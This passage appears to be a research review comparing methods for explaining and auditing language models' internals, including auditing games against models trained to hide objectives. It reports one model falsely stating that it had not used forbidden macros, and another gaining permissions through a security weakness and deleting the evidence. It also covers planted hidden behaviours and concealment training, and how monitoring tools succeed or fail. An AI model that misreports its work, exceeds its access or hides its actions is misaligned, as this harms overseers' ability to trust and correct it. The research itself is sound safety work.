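Munigety (May 2026) combines the different kinds of evidence in a five-stage procedure and applies it to GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. An explainer could contribute to every stage, but in different ways.

| Stage | Munigety's work on GPT-2 Small | Possible role for an explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe design | Wrote down seven hypotheses before the experiments | An agent drafts hypotheses and predictions; a person fixes what would count against them |
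| Feature extraction | Trained an SAE and found features for particular names | A model labels features, or an oracle or NLA reads activations |
| Causal validation | Patched attention heads and ablated features | An agent runs the interventions |
| Robustness testing | Changed the content words, names and sentence structure | An agent writes variants and repeats the interventions |
| Deployment | Tested features as monitors and estimated the cost of errors | An explainer acts as a monitor once researchers know its error rates |

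Each stage can show that an impression from the previous one was wrong. The fifteen name features account for only 31% of the activation's variance, compared with 99.7% for the full SAE, so they explain much less of what it contains than they seem to. The most selective features also weren't the ones that had the largest effects when ablated. Across ten features, the correlation between selectivity and ablation effect was −0.56. With so few features, this could be due to chance, but it doesn't support ranking features by selectivity.

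In robustness tests, the circuit's effect changed less than the features' effects did. After the change in sentence structure, patching head 9.9 restored 96% of the difference between the altered and normal runs, down from 102%. The features stayed active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. On names that Munigety had left out of the SAE's training data, none of the ten features was the most active, and three others took their place. A feature's label could therefore pass a detection test on new sentences and still poorly predict the effect of an intervention.

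The deployment stage is the least convincing because its estimated saving is hypothetical. Munigety estimates that a monitor would cut the cost of errors from $1,000 to $8.96 per 1,000 queries, using assumed costs and an assumed error rate. But the monitoring tests measured whether a feature could detect a name, not a wrong answer, and GPT-2 had answered every prompt in the initial test batch correctly.

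CHIVE shows that agents can already do much of the third and fourth stages when the intervention is a prompt edit. About 90% of the claims that reached the reproducibility check passed it. Designing a test that could prove a hypothesis wrong is harder to delegate. Agents studying small compiled networks wrote good hypotheses but weaker test plans. It helps to judge a claim by the measured change in behaviour rather than by the agent's account of the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues did this, so a weaker investigator may find less interesting causes without making the answers less valid. Qwen3.5-397B ran successful investigations at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

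## Moving to other models and other kinds of network

An agent that only edits prompts needs almost no changes to study a new language model, because it works entirely with text. A tool that reads activations depends much more on its target. Activation vectors can differ in size between models, and even when the sizes match, the same direction usually means different things in each. If the target doesn't process text, researchers also need a new way to show the evidence to the explainer and new tools for intervening on the target. Some of the patterns a network detects may also have no name in any human language.

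### Does a model explain itself best?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested how much it matters which model does the explaining. They trained explainers to answer three kinds of question, and used existing interpretability methods to work out the right answers:

- Which inputs activate a given SAE feature?
- How does the output change if an activation is replaced with one from another prompt?
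- How does the answer change if part of the prompt is removed?

For the first question, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received a feature's direction in place of a token's vector and learned to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. The explainers Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B also needed a linear map for each layer to convert the target's vectors into a form they could use.

The team then tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training, using a judge model to compare each new label with the existing one. They also used simulation scores to test the explainers on ordinary activations, which the explainers had never trained on. The table gives both scores out of 100.

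| Explainer | New SAE features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map starting from random values | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

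Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computations and explains them better than another model can, even a more capable one. The comparison with Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama supports this. But Llama-3-8B, which is also a different model, did as well as the target. Its activations are almost the same as the target's (a similarity of 97%, against 0.1% for Qwen), so a similar activation space seems to matter more than being the same model. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57 on new features, while the target itself scored 43.

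Part of the larger Llama's disadvantage also came from its input format. Its score on new features rose ten points when the team first trained the map to match the two models' activations on the same text. But on ordinary activations it still did worse than the untrained method, and so did Qwen. An explainer can evidently learn to label another model's features and still be poor at reading ordinary activations, which are what an auditor would usually have.

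A well-matched explainer also learns from fewer labels. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features and Qwen reached 35%. This is useful because labels are expensive and often wrong. The team examined 100 of the trained explainer's labels that the judge had scored at zero, and attributed only about 27% to the explainer's mistakes and over 40% to faulty or ambiguous reference labels. For one feature that was active on phrases like "rather than", the reference label described technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

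Qwen3-8B was the target for the other two tasks. In the patching task, the target might be given "Paris is the capital of" with one activation replaced by its counterpart from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. A trained Qwen got both parts right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama and 5% for an untrained Qwen. In the third task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a line such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict the effect of removing the hint. Qwen was right 83% of the time and Llama 58%.

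This last result seems to conflict with that of Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who found that Llama could predict the effects of editing Qwen's prompts as well as Qwen could. One likely reason is that the hint task allows a shortcut. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by simply answering the question, which requires no information about its internal workings. Llama can't do the same because it would sometimes choose a different answer. This shortcut would have helped less with Karvonen and colleagues' claims, which already named the behaviour.

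### Reading one model with another

If the explainer has to resemble its target, researchers need a new explainer for every model. In *Meta-Models*, an early attempt to avoid this, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on questions about sentiment, emotion and language, then tested whether it could detect that Llama was lying.

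Phi-2 scored about 75% after training on film-review sentiment alone. Adding the emotion and language questions lowered this to about 50%, which is chance. The untrained model scored about 20%, probably because it often failed to give a usable yes or no. Some of the gain from training may therefore just be learning to answer in the right form. When the team repeated the experiment with InternLM2.5, the language questions helped instead. Costarelli and colleagues averaged only two runs for each result, so it is hard to tell which of these differences are real. The experiment suggests that an explainer from another family can pick up something about deception without training on it, but not that it does so reliably.

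*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) puts most of the adjustment into a separate adapter, which converts an activation into a series of vectors that the explainer can process like words. The researchers first trained the adapter so that the explainer could rebuild the input text, then trained both together to answer questions about that text. They used Qwen3-4B as the explainer to read activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models.

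Qwen's answers about Llama-3.1-8B activations had an average BERTScore of 0.369. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to the correct one. Llama scored 0.379 reading its own activations by the same method, and an activation oracle built from Llama scored 0.362. The team also froze an explainer trained on Qwen's activations and trained only a new adapter for Llama. This lowered the score to 0.346, so most of what the explainer had learned could be reused.

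That is far better than the Ministral model that scored 0% on currency questions when reading Llama. The tests differ, but learning to rebuild the text first probably helps, since skipping that stage lowered the scores. A smaller explainer can also save compute. Each round of training took less than half as many GPU-hours when a 4-billion-parameter explainer read Gemma-3-12B as when Gemma read itself.

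The word "universal" in the title refers only to reusing the explainer, since each layer of each target model still needs its own adapter. The inputs were at most 64 tokens long, and all the questions were about the input text, so text inversion would be enough to answer them. When the researchers removed the adapter's output, the trained explainer still did much better than an untrained one on classification questions, though not on questions about specific facts. Learned guessing therefore accounts for a good deal of the classification scores.

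Labels for SAE features can transfer in a similar way. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained Gemma-3-27B to label a feature from its direction alone, without any example passages. To label features from the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, they fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to the large one's, using ordinary text:

A(x) = Wx + b.

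A feature v is something added to an activation h, so the relevant quantity is how much it changes the map's output:

A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv.

The constant b cancels, and the large model receives Wv. Fitting W takes no labels at all.

On the strictest general test, the transferred labeller's labels for the 1-billion-parameter model agreed with existing ones 17.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% when that model had learned to label its own features. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the transferred labeller did worse than the model's own (32.1% against 39.4%). A stronger explainer may make up for the mismatch between models when the target is very weak, but each figure comes from a single run and the first gain is small. All three models belong to one family and split text into the same tokens, which made it easy to match their activations. The labeller transferred more easily to a second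 SAE trained on the same layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, where it needed no map and agreed with 65.9% of the existing labels.

Activations translated from one model to another can closely match the receiving model's own and still be unusable. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a linear map between two Pythia models with an R² of about 0.88, but inserting the translated activations helped the receiving model no more than inserting nothing. The study covers one pair of models and one kind of task, but it is a good reason to test an explainer's answers as well as the fit of its map.

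Choosing the layer is also difficult. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that each layer in one model corresponds to a band of neighbouring layers in another. The researchers used a map that allows for this to move a hallucination probe and a steering intervention between models, so transfer isn't an advantage unique to language-model explainers.

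Researchers often depend on whichever explainers someone has already trained. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares NLAs with an activation oracle on Gemma-3-12B but not on Qwen2.5-7B, because nobody had released an oracle for the Qwen model.

### Language models built differently

Mixture-of-experts models process text like any other language model, so an explainer can still learn from example passages. The difficulty is deciding which passages to show it. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, wanted a label for each expert, which is a whole block of neurons and has no single activation value. They couldn't use the router's weight alone, because the router can select an expert that then contributes almost nothing. They therefore defined an expert's activity on a token x as

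g(x) · ‖E(x)‖,

where g(x) is the router's weight and ‖E(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output. If one expert has a weight of 0.4 and an output of length 1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 10, their activities are 0.4 and 1.0. The second matters more, although the router favoured the first.

With this change, the usual labelling procedure worked well. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a label from the 20 passages where an expert was most active and the tokens it promoted there. In a detection test against passages that had activated other experts, most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

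Herbst and colleagues also tested what the experts do. For 30 experts in the model OLMoE, they had Gemini use each expert's label to write sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so any expert the router selects is likely to rank that high, which weakens this evidence. The test also estimates contributions without switching any expert off, so it doesn't show that the expert is necessary to produce the word.

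Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, labelled experts indirectly. They trained an SAE on the combined output of all the experts in a layer. Before any threshold, the activation of feature i is

f_i = Σ_j g_j (w_i · u_j) + b_i,

where u_j is the output of expert j, g_j is its router weight, and w_i and b_i belong to the SAE. Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution, so the team could work out which experts drive which features. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest contributor supplied 51% of a feature's activation on average, while the highest router weight averaged only 23%. GPT-5.5 then labelled up to 2,000 features for each expert. One expert's features were mostly about Java and Android, and another's about geography and weather.

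Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks and don't represent broad subjects, while Zhuo and colleagues found groups of experts for subjects like code and mathematics, with each expert covering a subfield. Both accounts could be partly true, since an expert for LaTeX brackets also works within a subject. But the difference may come from what the researchers chose to show the explainer, which is likely to describe a subject when given 2,000 feature labels and a task when given a list of promoted tokens.

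A fluent description can also make an expert look more meaningful than it is. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) had three language models rate the coherence of 2,041 experts from lists of each expert's most characteristic tokens. High ratings partly reflected grammatical similarity, such as a shared part of speech, rather than shared meaning.

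Recurrent models are a harder case because a recurrent layer keeps a running memory instead of looking back at every earlier token. Some new models combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, three quarters of the layers that mix information between tokens are a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. When Torrielli and colleagues trained an activation oracle for this model, the standard code added trainable weights only to the attention layers, because the recurrent ones used different names for their parts. The oracle learned poorly until the team fixed this and changed how the code collected activations. It then reached about the same error as the oracle for Qwen3-8B, in 36 hours on one GPU. These fixes were small because the model still has a residual stream, which supplies the kind of vector an oracle takes as input.

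The recurrent memory is a matrix. Each token adds an update k vᵀ, the product of two vectors. If k = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the update is a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). An ordinary SAE feature is a single vector, so it can't stand in for such an update. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) therefore uses an SAE whose features are matrices of the same form. In the main test, Young replaced one of the model's updates with the matching feature. In 92.4% of cases in Qwen3.5-0.8B, this kept the final prediction closer to the original than deleting the update did. The figure was 88.1% for Mamba-2, another recurrent model, but in the larger Qwen3.5-4B the features did no better than chance.

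A language model could label these features from passages in the usual way, since the target model still takes text as input. But checking what the features do requires Young's new interventions, and the labels might not carry over to a retrained SAE. When Young retrained the SAE from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the individual features reappeared.

### Showing an explainer images

For an image model, researchers have to replace the passages with pictures. MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) learned to describe neurons from people's descriptions of image regions. Zhao, Qian and colleagues wanted to avoid that manual work in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (2023). They found the images that activated a neuron most, then covered one small area at a time and measured how much the activation changed. This showed which part of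 each image the neuron was responding to.

To get possible labels, they asked GPT-3 for visual features that distinguish each category in the dataset. They then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find the label that best fitted the neuron's image regions. The method worked on two older convolutional networks and a vision transformer without retraining. The labels often resembled those of five human observers, although they illustrate this with examples and give no overall score.

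Switching off a neuron labelled "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado" reduced the network's accuracy on pictures of guacamole by 84%. The network relies on this neuron to recognise guacamole, but the experiment doesn't test whether the label describes the neuron correctly. A neuron that responded to lumpy green textures, or to bowls of green food, could have caused the same drop. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need pictures of green soup or of avocado that isn't mashed. MAIA, an agent introduced in 2024, can run such experiments because it has tools for generating and editing images.

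The method of Zhao, Qian and colleagues also has to choose a phrase from a list. If a neuron detects something missing from GPT-3's list, CLIP still returns the closest phrase, and the label doesn't show that the fit is poor.

### A unit without a name

Explainers that write freely can make the same mistake, even about text. Meng and colleagues give the example of feature 115968 in Gemma-3-27B, which is active on "gu" at the start of unrelated words, such as "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume". English has no word for this category. Neuronpedia's label is "Gu followed by letters or syllables", and the trained labeller wrote "gu- prefix". Both are fairly accurate, though "prefix" might wrongly suggest that "gu" has its own meaning in these words, as "un-" does in others.

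An explainer that looked for a more familiar concept could have written "foreign names and loanwords". This label is invented, but it fits all three examples and would sound more insightful than the real ones. It would also do reasonably well in a detection test against random text. Better test words would reveal the problem:

| Test word | Prediction from "foreign names and loanwords" | Prediction from "words beginning with 'gu'" |
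|---|---|---|
| Guillaume | Active | Active |
| Versace | Active | Inactive |
| gutsy | Inactive | Active |
| begun | Inactive | Inactive |

Even the second label could be wrong about "gutsy". If the model's tokenizer treats "guts" as one token, the feature may never receive "gu" separately and could stay inactive. The correct description would then be about how the model splits words, which few people have reason to name.

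A reader can at least notice the shared letters in the words, but someone studying a protein model can't check a label so easily. None of the studies above covers proteins, genomes, sound, games or time series, so their scores are weak evidence of how well explainers would do there. But the problem of missing names is likely to be worse in these areas, because the explainer learned its concepts from human writing and the target did not.

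Suppose a feature in a protein model is active on the same short stretch of amino acids in 20 proteins, and 15 of these are kinases, a group of enzymes. An explainer might label it "kinase active site". Researchers could compare the positions where the feature is active with the active sites recorded in a database. They could also test the label on new proteins, including kinases that lack the stretch and non-kinases that contain it. If the feature was active on the stretch in both kinds of protein that contain it, but not on active sites without it, the label would be wrong.

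However, the database can't supply the right label because it contains only patterns people have already identified. A feature that matches no entry might be noise or a real pattern that nobody has recorded. Scoring labels only by their agreement with the database would therefore reward an explainer for choosing the nearest familiar name. It would be better to let the explainer answer that the pattern has no established name and describe the sequence as exactly as it can, then score the description by whether it predicts the feature's activity on new proteins.

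## Comparing with hand-built methods in a full audit

In an audit, an investigator looks for a hidden behaviour or goal in a model without knowing what it might be. Researchers often propose activation oracles and NLAs for this job, and hand-built procedures also exist, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

A fair comparison gives every method the same target, access and budget. An investigator who can search the training data, or compare the target with its original version, has a much easier task than one who has only the finished model. The budget should include people's time as well as compute, since a hand-built pipeline may need a lot of tuning before it works. The comparison should also include a method that only talks to the target, because even an explainer that beats every hand-built tool for reading activations is unnecessary if a well-chosen question gets the same answer.

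### Secrets and fine-tunes

Karvonen and colleagues compared their activation oracles with hand-tuned methods on four tasks. Three of these use models that an earlier team had trained to keep a secret. The first is the secret-word game. In the second, the model acts on a belief about the user's gender but denies having one. In the third, a version of Llama-3.3-70B receives a question and an extra instruction in base64, a standard way to encode text as letters and digits. The model follows this "side constraint" but never mentions it.

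The earlier team had tried five tools that use the model's internals and five that don't. Karvonen and colleagues compared the published results of that team's tuned pipelines with the oracle's answer to a single question.

| Task | Hand-built method | Its tuning | Its score | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side constraint | Logit lens | Pipeline tuned for the task | 52% | 59% |
| Secret word | Logit lens | Pipeline tuned for the task | 4% | 21% |
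| Describing a fine-tune | Activation Difference Lens | Strength tuned over about 100 trial runs | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The oracle also beat the best hand-built method, which was based on SAE features, at identifying the user's gender. Its lead on the side constraint is small, though. When Karvonen and colleagues inserted the activations one layer later in a more narrowly trained oracle, its score on this task rose by 11%, so ordinary engineering choices can matter as much as the choice of method. The task is also a little artificial, because an auditor who had the whole prompt could decode the instruction.

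Methods that only prompt the model were harder to beat. The best of these on all three tasks was to have the model continue the user's message from a phrase like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two tasks and did worse on the third.

For the last task, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. An agent had to identify the topic of the fine-tuning using descriptions of the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt. The hand-built Activation Difference Lens produces such descriptions by combining Patchscopes with steering. It works best when the steering is almost strong enough to make the model incoherent, so it needs a lot of tuning. The oracle received the same difference vectors with one fixed question, "Can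 you describe what is happening in this text?"

Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, slightly better than methods that only used prompts. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning. A higher score requires noticing that something is wrong with the model, but most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so 2 may be close to the maximum. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally good. It is stronger evidence that the oracle takes less effort to apply once trained, because it needed no tuning for the task and had never been trained on difference vectors.

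### Looking for a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in a longer audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective to do whatever it believes reward models prefer. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during its training. The target first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to recommending a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

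The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it lacked knowledge of the published research on this game. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. To win, it had to find the root cause of the target's odd habits, which was that the target had learned that they exploit errors in reward models. Finding only a habit, such as putting chocolate in everything, did not count as a win.

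According to Anthropic, agents with no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to show one of its habits and then found NLA explanations describing the habit as an instance of "known reward model biases". Even with an NLA, an auditor would need seven or eight runs on average to get one right answer, and would have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

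SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned the contents of the documents. This is a real advantage of the method, since an auditor can copy a production model in the same way, but it means the result depends on more than how well each tool reads activations.

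Two other choices may have favoured the NLA. First, the team trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to prefer the earlier layer. Second, the team added a clause to the existing rubric that Claude Opus 4.6 used to grade the reports. The clause gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old rubric had undervalued. The change seems reasonable, and the team calibrated the grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, but the new clause helps the kind of report that an NLA produces.

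The NLA still raised agents' win rate when they could search all the training data, but it gave no benefit when they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, who mostly searched the data from later training because they assumed that misalignment comes from there. An ordinary text search can therefore work better than an activation reader if the cause is written down somewhere and the agent looks in the right place. The NLA is more useful when nobody has the data or no single document states the cause.

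### Fourteen behaviours and twelve tools

The hidden-objective game has only one target model, so its result could depend on details of that model. Human teams have also played it, and three of four found the objective, but a team can't play again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems by building 56 target models and using agents as auditors.

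Each target is a copy of Llama-3.3-70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. The team then trained all of them not to confess, using two methods. The milder one shows the model examples of good concealment, and the stronger one, KTO, also penalises examples of confession.

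The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and in most conditions had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. This scoring is generous, because a real auditor would have to rule out the other nine. The team ran each combination of target and tool 16 times, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

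| Available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and the same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

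The three best tools don't use activations. In text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the target's reply. "Scaffolded" means another language model writes many varied inputs for the tool, and the agent receives all the results.

How much activation-based tools helped depended on how the team had trained the target. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Activation oracles and one type of steering helped most. On models that had learned from conversations, the average hardly changed. On models with the stronger concealment training, these tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared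 with chat alone. No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points on the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

Scaffolded text completion has a similar limitation. It found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents, probably because a model that continues raw text tends to produce text like its training documents. Its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest targets. *AuditBench* therefore supports using language models to generate good prompts, but some of the gain may come from how the researchers planted the behaviours.

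### When a good tool doesn't help the agent

A tool can bring up the right evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

Agents may not use the tool enough. Agents given plain text completion never called it in two thirds of the runs. With prefilling, they often made the target begin with words it would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because it takes these decisions away from the agent.

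A noisy tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Agents with Petri transcripts asked the target about a third as many questions as agents that could only chat. They identified a model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for the chat-only agents. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

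An agent may notice the evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. For example, one target writes code that passes only the given tests and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE returned features about the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for this behavior.

In some cases a tool made a large difference. One target is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone asks about specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It found it in 8 runs with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, but two of the scaffolded prompting tools led to 15 successes each. This target was one of the twelve the team had used to develop the tools, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

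The oracle replaced one hand-built part, but Sheshadri and colleagues had to build a new pipeline around it, which bears on the claim that oracles are general-purpose. Whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle one question, Sheshadri and colleagues collected activations from 50 generic prompts and asked the oracle five times at every token. They then had to filter the output in several stages, developed by trial and error, before an agent could use it.

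### How realistic are planted behaviours?

All of these games use behaviours that researchers planted with a short, narrow fine-tune, which may make them unusually easy to detect from activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting each behaviour in different ways. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They used two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion.

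A model that shows its behaviour more often could be easier to audit for that reason alone. The team therefore adjusted the training so that models trained to have the same behaviour showed it about equally often, usually to within 6 percentage points. They then used activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering to compare each trained model's activations on unrelated prompts with those of the model it was trained from.

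The results varied widely between versions of the same behaviour, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one behaviour to another. But models trained with the most realistic method were usually among the hardest to read with oracles and steering. This method adds the behaviour during a model's normal later training, without a separate fine-tune, by modifying some of the data its developers used.

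The drop was larger when the team planted a behaviour by distillation, which here means training a clean model on the outputs of a model that already has the behaviour. Oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models and 16.3% for distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% for distilled models whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the activations. A distilled model learns from its teacher's normal way of writing, so it may not pick up this trace. If so, some of the oracles' success in earlier games came from detecting the fine-tuning rather than the behaviour.

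The usual safeguard is to mix unrelated data into the fine-tune. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary chat into their fine-tunes on bad advice, and the fine-tuning data for two of the three kinds of secret-keeping model was 90% chat. But in eight comparisons on OLMo, Szablewski and colleagues found that adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder for oracles to detect in two, easier in two and about the same in four. Mixing may still help with other models or proportions, but an auditor can't assume that it makes a test realistic.

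The study has several limits. Its billion-parameter models are too small for sophisticated deception, and a larger oracle might read distilled models better. The best results also required comparison with the original model, which auditors of production models often don't have. None of the planted behaviours is natural, so the study shows how much scores depend on the planting method, but not which method best reproduces natural behaviours. The study of everyday behaviours by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used no planted behaviours and found no benefit from the tools, though it investigated causes rather than hidden behaviours.

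### Investigations of real models

The best-documented success outside these games involves the language-switching fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to five transcripts in which Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations mentioned the language Claude would switch to long before it switched, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the references to Russian began before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

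The explanations suggested that Claude was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. So the team hypothesized that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples like this.

This is good evidence that an NLA can point investigators in the right direction, because the faulty data exists whether or not the explanations are accurate. It is weaker evidence that they needed the NLA. An engineer who saw Russian answers to English prompts might well have searched for training examples in which the two languages differ, and nobody ran the investigation without the NLA to compare. In a second case, Claude kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its own working gave 24. Before using an NLA to investigate, the team already suspected that Claude had memorised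 problems with wrong answers.

Other cases concern motives, which are harder to check. In one transcript from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Reading the script was enough to see that the line was false. The NLA explanations added a motive, describing the line as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing mention a similar case, in which an early version of the same model exploited a security weakness to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

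Searching a model's own neurons for hidden behaviours takes less work, because nobody has to train an explainer. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron's weights in a fine-tuned model with its weights in the original to find the neurons behind several planted behaviours, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. They report that neurons help an auditor find such behaviours. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons they selected generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The method is only partly hand-built, since people designed the weight comparison but language models help choose the neurons. It also requires the original model.

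Demand for such investigations is growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to tracing the causes of real incidents and monitoring for misbehaviour that models don't mention. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If this trend continues, auditors will learn less from transcripts, and the advantage of prompting in *AuditBench* could shrink. A reliable activation reader would then be more valuable, but current ones would still need to become more accurate.

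### The cost of reading every token

An auditor who doesn't know where a behaviour shows up would ideally read the activations at every token. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per explanation, so covering a 100,000-token transcript would take about 50 million tokens. Explaining the average of each group of 64 activations instead would take about 780,000.

Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA to accept such averages over windows of 4 to 256 activations. With wide windows, this NLA found secret words and injected concepts more often than one trained only on single activations.

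The alternative, choosing which tokens to read, again requires knowledge of the model. In the hidden-objective audit, the useful explanations appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where earlier research had found reward-model features. Someone who read fifty random tokens could easily have missed these explanations.

Continuous monitoring is even more demanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token a model produces during reinforcement learning, but think probes and SAEs might use little enough compute. A developer could use a probe to scan everything and run an NLA only on the passages it flags, although the probe would miss any problem nobody had thought to train it for.
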